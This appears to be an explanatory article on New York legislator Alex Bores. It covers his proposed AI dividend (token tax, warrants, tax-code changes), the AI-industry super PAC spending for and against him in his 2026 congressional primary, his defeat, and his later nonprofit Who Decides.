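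Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed rules to protect people. Bores first told Klein "I agree with that" and said Congress should pass real regulation today. When Klein pressed him on the moratorium, he said that if he could pass any bill, he would choose the regulation over the moratorium. He thought the proposal made sense as a negotiating tactic but would not pass in a divided Congress. He never said whether he would vote for it. Lasher, who beat him in the primary, supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios.

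### How the AI dividend would work

In December 2025 Bores told Zeballos-Roig that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be part of the answer if AI produced "truly untold riches". In April 2026 he turned this into the AI dividend, direct payments that would begin only if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* quoted him comparing it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. He said government had to prepare because, for the first time, the makers of a technology were openly aiming to replace all human labour.

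Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, an article he wrote during the campaign, named three possible triggers:

- a sustained fall in labour-force participation
- a squeeze on wages in the affected industries
- rapid productivity growth from AI without matching growth in jobs

He wanted economic conditions to start the payments, "not political discretion". But he gave no figures for the thresholds, and the choice of measure matters too. Labour-force participation counts people looking for work as well as those who have it, so it could stay level through mass layoffs. It also falls when a population ages. Someone would have to decide how much of any change was due to AI, so some discretion would remain.

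Once the programme started, it would fund direct payments, retraining and education, and public oversight of AI, with money from three sources.

The first is a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process and companies use to bill for AI. Revenue would rise as businesses used more AI. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, objected that it could penalise useful research. A drug company might use billions of tokens to search for a treatment without replacing any workers, while another firm might use far fewer to replace a clerk. In his article, Bores limits the tax to commercial use, which would spare university laboratories but not the drug company. He told Klein that it might apply only where AI replaces human labour. That would meet Gimbel's objection in principle, but tax officials would have to work out which work people would otherwise have done.

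The second source is warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Bores would set that price far above the current one, so the warrants would pay out only if an AI company became wildly successful. In an invented example, a company has 1 billion shares worth $1,000 each, and the government receives warrants to buy 100 million new shares at $5,000 each.

- If the price rises to $4,000, the warrants pay nothing, even though the company is worth four times as much.
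- If the price is $10,000 after the company issues the new shares, the government pays $500 billion for shares worth $1 trillion. Its gain is $500 billion, or about $1,470 for each of 340 million Americans.

That is a one-time gain, so the warrants could support a basic income only if they covered several such companies or a larger share of each. The warrants could also fail as insurance if competition made AI cheap. Bores expects AI companies to be worth most when they have replaced the most workers, but in that case the profits would go to the businesses that use AI, and the warrants would expire worthless even though workers had lost their jobs.

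Sanders's June 2026 plan avoids that problem but would cost the companies much more. He would take 50% of the shares of large AI companies and pay Americans a yearly 5% dividend from the fund, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Bores's warrants would cost shareholders nothing unless the company's value rose sharply. Bores told Klein that investors would welcome the warrants now as a way for the public to share in the upside, but would call them a seizure of wealth if the government waited until a company had succeeded.

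The third source is the tax code. Bores argues that it favours machines over people, because companies can write off AI investments but pay extra taxes when they hire. He leaves out that companies can also deduct wages. Still, payroll taxes add to the cost of an employee, and generous write-offs can make equipment cheaper. He would reduce the write-offs when an investment "leads to less work" and make hiring cheaper. These changes should raise money and slow the replacement of workers.

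### The displaced truck driver

Klein's main objection was that AI will not take everyone's job at once. He imagined a truck driver who earns $80,000 to $120,000 a year, loses the job to an autonomous truck, and receives a basic income of $37,000, while Klein keeps his podcast and gets the same cheque. A real dividend would probably be smaller and leave the driver even worse off, because paying $37,000 a year to roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $9.8 trillion, well above the federal budget.

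Bores agreed and said that a basic income "by itself is insufficient". He would combine it with the tax changes and with retraining, though he admitted that retraining programmes have a really bad record. His most original suggestion was to keep requiring human licences for five or ten years in jobs that take years to qualify for, even after AI can do the work. Companies would still need licence holders, so workers could turn their training into a kind of equity. This would help a licensed driver more directly than a universal payment would, but it would do little for office workers, most of whom have no licence.

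Klein asked how the idea would apply to Waymo, the driverless taxi company that wanted to enter New York City. Bores suggested requiring Waymo to buy medallions, the permits that New York's yellow cabs need, and spending the money on retraining displaced drivers. He acknowledged that medallions might protect their owners rather than the drivers. Asked whether the city should let Waymo in, he said it was a question of speed and that the cars were not ready for New York. He conceded that nobody had yet developed a full policy solution for disruption this fast.

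## What does he say about the AI industry's political money?

Bores needed a seat in Congress to pursue his federal plan, and within weeks of entering the race he faced opposition from Leading the Future. The group had launched in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, Joe Lonsdale and others. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake, a super PAC that had campaigned against critics of cryptocurrency in 2024. One of Fairshake's targets, Senator Sherrod Brown, lost his seat, according to Politico's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

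Bores learned from an "ominous call" on November 16, 2025, that he was the group's first target. Three weeks later, the group said it would spend at least $10 million. He told the story in *Alex Bores: Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), published in The Nation on June 16, a week before the primary.

He admits that the threat rattled him at first, but he quickly put it to use. On X he listed his computer science degree, two patents and nearly a decade in technology, and wrote that if the group was scared of people who understood its business, "they are telling on themselves". Common Dreams reported that he then linked to his donation page and asked for help against "Trump megadonors writing all tech policy". He told a workshop in Washington that he simply forwarded the group's threats to his constituents. When Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg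 of bipartisan populist fury* asked about the group's portrayal of him, he said the group seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

The "Trump megadonors" line is fair to the funders, since Brockman, Lonsdale and Marc Andreessen all gave heavily to Trump, but less so to the group as a whole. Vlasto was chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, a Democratic governor, and some Republicans distrusted Leading the Future for being too bipartisan, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI take their beef to the midterm elections* (Nguyen, 2026).

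Bores had expected the group to avoid AI in its adverts because the public favours safety rules. He was mostly right, although the first advert, in December, attacked the RAISE Act. The second, six weeks later, attacked his years at Palantir. Vlasto said the group chose that subject based on what works in a Democratic primary. Bores pointed out the irony that Lonsdale, who was paying for the attack, had co-founded Palantir.

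### Who was the campaign meant to frighten?

Bores argued that the spending against him was aimed more at other politicians than at his own seat. He told The Ezra Klein Show in April 2026 that the group had publicly said it wanted to make an example of him so that other politicians would avoid AI regulation. He said members of Congress were telling him privately that they were watching to see whether "the money just swamps everything". In The Nation, he predicted that his defeat would have a "chilling effect" in every statehouse and congressional office, while a victory would show that a candidate could withstand the spending.

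In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he explained the size of the campaign by comparing the investors' $100 million to a venture capital investment, because the returns "could be trillions". He gave no source for the trillions, but his reasoning holds even at much lower odds than investors usually accept. If friendly laws were worth $1 trillion to the donors, they would break even on $100 million with a one in 10,000 chance of securing them.

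Molly White, an independent researcher who criticises the technology industry, told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs were really sending a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said much the same about the super PACs on both sides. Leading the Future had promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians across the country who got in the way of its agenda.

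The claim that the group feared Bores's expertise is harder to support. The group's public complaints were about his bill, and it could have targeted him as the bill's lead sponsor in the Assembly whatever his degree was in. His district also offered the group unusual publicity and a crowded field, in which any one candidate was likely to lose.

Leading the Future says it supports regulation, provided Congress takes the lead. It called the RAISE Act "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the American AI industry, and argued that such state laws could let China win the AI race. On the day of the primary, its spokesperson told Janssen that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" (*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, 2026).

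Bores did not believe it. He told Klein that the group objected to "any regulation whatsoever", and that if it sincerely wanted a national framework it would be supporting him. But *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group had accepted the amended RAISE Act, which counts against his first claim. His second claim doesn't follow either, because his federal plan would add independent safety testing to New York's rules, and a group could want a national law without wanting that one. Still, the group never explained well why it kept treating him as an extremist after accepting the law he had negotiated.

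### How much money, and from whom?

The rival money came through several groups, the largest of which was Public First Action. It is part of a network that former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. The group put its first $450,000 into the race that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

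Totals for the race differ mainly because reporters counted on different days. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) gave the fullest count before the polls closed. The later figures come from Politico's report on the result, which Encode reprinted as *Politico: Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

| Reported in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
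|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $450,000 | Bloomberg Government |
| April 21 | $2.5 million | No figure given | The Ezra Klein Show |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | Over $10 million, plus a pledge of about $3.5 million | Brown and colleagues |
| June 23 | $8.15 million | $19.4 million | Nguyen |
| After the primary | $8 million | Over $18 million | Encode |

Leading the Future spent less than the $10 million it had promised, and more than two thirds of its spending came in the last two months. By the end, AI-linked groups had spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him.

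Public First Action provided about $12 million of the money supporting Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who has his own super PAC, pledged $3.5 million. Another group, Dream NYC, started with a very large donation from one Anthropic employee.

*'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) put all outside spending on the race at more than $40 million. This fits the smaller totals because it includes money unrelated to AI. The AI-linked groups account for about $27.5 million and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher, which leaves at least $2.5 million from everyone else. The $40 million is the least reliable of these figures, because the article Gioino cites for it does not contain it.

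Leading the Future told Janssen that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, but in this race it had been attacking Bores for about two months before Public First Action's first advert. Kovacevich argues more convincingly that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not been promoting state AI laws.

### Organised people, organised money

In The Nation, Bores wrote that "the only answer to organized money is organized people", by which he meant labour unions and a volunteer campaign. He compared himself to Franklin Roosevelt, who told a crowd in 1936 that he welcomed the hatred of the rich. Bores said he likewise welcomed Leading the Future's spending, which he called "a credential".

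The article names four of Leading the Future's backers but doesn't mention Anthropic, Public First Action or Larsen. When it came out, AI-linked groups had already spent more supporting Bores than opposing him. Readers who knew the race only from his article would have thought that volunteers were facing $10 million in opposing money without outside help.

The unions had their own super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, funded by the American Federation of Teachers, the Working Families Party and others. Wimbish (2026) reported in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* that it spent $250,000 on two adverts for Bores in the last week. That is just over 1% of what the AI-linked groups spent for him.

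Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores in a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Vlasto said that Anthropic and its allies had bought Bores.

Bores rarely answered directly. When Klein raised Anthropic's money in April, he talked about Leading the Future. His campaign avoided discussing the groups that supported him, although the ban on coordinating with a super PAC does not stop a candidate from criticising one or asking it to stay out. His clearest reply was a written statement to Brown and colleagues in June. He said that teachers, technology workers, safety advocates and progressive activists had united behind him, and that the contest was not between companies but "one ideology versus another".

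He had been more open about individual donors. In the last quarter of 2025 he raised about $364,000 from employees of major AI labs and about $420,000 from people connected to AI safety groups. He told Politico that many people in the industry "want reasonable regulations".

Bores introduced the RAISE Act almost a year before Anthropic gave anything to Public First Action, so the money cannot have bought his position. Carson said his side had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic's donation, which would make the company's share 40% of the first $50 million.

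But this only answers the charge of bribery. Klein worried that anyone who wants to regulate AI will need their own "AI patron", and the race supports this. Bores survived the attack with help from Anthropic, a company his laws would regulate. A candidate whose proposals Anthropic disliked might not get that help, and "one ideology versus another" doesn't address this problem.

### Do 80% of Americans agree with him?

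Bores often says that the public is on his side. He told Klein that about 10% of Americans want to put AI back in the bottle and another 10%, represented by Leading the Future, want to "let it rip". He said the other 80% see benefits and risks, think AI is moving too fast and want a say in how it develops. In September he told Gioino that 80% want more regulation, "across parties". Polls support these two claims to different degrees.

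A 2025 Gallup poll comes closest, finding that 80% of Americans favoured AI safety even if it meant slower development, according to NOTUS. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, 65% said government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. So Bores is right that a majority in each party wants more regulation, but 80% is too high on this measure, and the parties differ more than he suggests.

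His own organisation's poll of 1,502 registered voters contradicts part of what he told Klein. Only half said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

The 10% groups look more like rhetoric than measurement. Someone who wants AI gone would presumably choose safety over speed in Gallup's question and so be counted in the 80%. In a Pew poll that Wimbish cites, 40% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to help. People with either view can still favour regulation, but these figures are not evidence of a large, hopeful middle with small fringes of equal size. The scheme also puts Leading the Future at the opposite extreme from people who want to abolish AI, even though the group says it wants a national law.

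A harder problem for Bores is that people can agree with him about AI without basing their vote on it. AI came last of the 13 issues in his organisation's poll. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although no other issue had gained as much importance. Bores had told NOTUS that he expected AI to matter more to voters as it affected their jobs and bills. The trend supports him, but AI was still a low priority for voters by June 2026.

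### After the defeat

Bores lost by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives the result as 39.1% for Lasher and 35% for Bores. In his concession speech, Bores said that he had not entered the race "to make a point about AI", that a handful of oligarchs had decided to make an example of it, and that "we did not back down" (Peltz and Izaguirre, 2026, *Jack Schlossberg, Kennedy scion and sardonic social media star, loses*).

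By Bores's account in The Nation, this result should have frightened politicians everywhere. The winner, Lasher, gave the first evidence against that. He told both AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores.

Leading the Future did not celebrate in its election-night statement, which left out Bores's name and endorsed "strong and smart guardrails". An unnamed person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in this way. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI and had advised the Trump White House on AI, thought one could reasonably argue that the group should have backed Bores, because Lasher wanted a moratorium on data centres.

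Advocates of regulation claimed some success. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed".

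Calvin is probably right that the attacks made Bores better known. Nguyen (2026) reports in *AI tried to bury this politician* that a poll in May had him two points behind Lasher, and that his campaign had not bought an advert of its own until May 11. His campaign also said its private polling showed that voters who heard the attacks became more likely to support him. But a campaign has good reason to publicise such a finding, and groups supporting him were already advertising by then. The result doesn't show how much he gained from the backlash and how much from $19 million of help.

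Other candidates did not go quiet:

- Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, won his state Senate race in the same week after attacking AI super PACs. He said he would keep working on AI.
- Six days after the New York primary, Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, had an AI plan tougher than Bernie Sanders's, according to Janssen (2026), in *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*.
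- By July, Democrats around the country were running on AI safety, as Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) reported.
- By September, members of Congress were pushing to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Hajdari (2026), in *A gamble with our lives*.

So the broad chilling effect that Bores predicted did not happen. A narrower effect would be hard to detect, because nobody records the bills that nervous legislators decide not to write. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who works on technology, said in the spring that she and her colleagues in other states were "all pretty nervous", but that the pressure had also made them more eager to help each other.

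Calvin says politicians kept talking about AI because the money spent defending Bores showed them that they might get the same protection. If he is right, Leading the Future lost its power to frighten people partly because another set of AI donors matched it. Politics had also changed since November, as the White House became more interested in regulating frontier models and OpenAI began to support stricter state laws.

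### Who Decides and the Coxon resignation

Bores launched Who Decides on September 15, 2026 with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. The nonprofit had raised $10 million and wanted to raise another $20 million in 2027, ahead of the 2028 elections. He told Gioino that he wished he had the resources to outspend Leading the Future. Instead, Who Decides will work through organisations already active in 11 battleground states.

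It aims to help groups that Democrats already trust develop their own AI agendas, and to find "a shared floor" of policies that they all support. Bores had some experience of finding such agreement, because 55 organisations with quite different concerns had backed the RAISE Act. He thinks voters already have "an answer key in their head" for a subject like Medicare, but that even the questions about AI are still open. The project is closer to organising people than anything the super PACs did for him, though it also needs a lot of money. It also has competitors, as former Obama and Biden officials had started a similar project in July and another Democratic group followed in November, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

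The launch came a week after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before he would have received any of his shares, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of Anthropic's technology.

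Bores told Gioino that 16 members of Congress had contacted him in the week since the resignation, and seven major presidential candidates since his primary. All were Democrats, though he said he would talk to anyone. His count fits the Associated Press's *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026), which came out three days later. It is the opposite of what he had predicted in The Nation. But he had told Klein in April that policy frameworks are "cheap" and that what counts is who will spend political capital to pass a law, and asking him for advice takes very little political capital.
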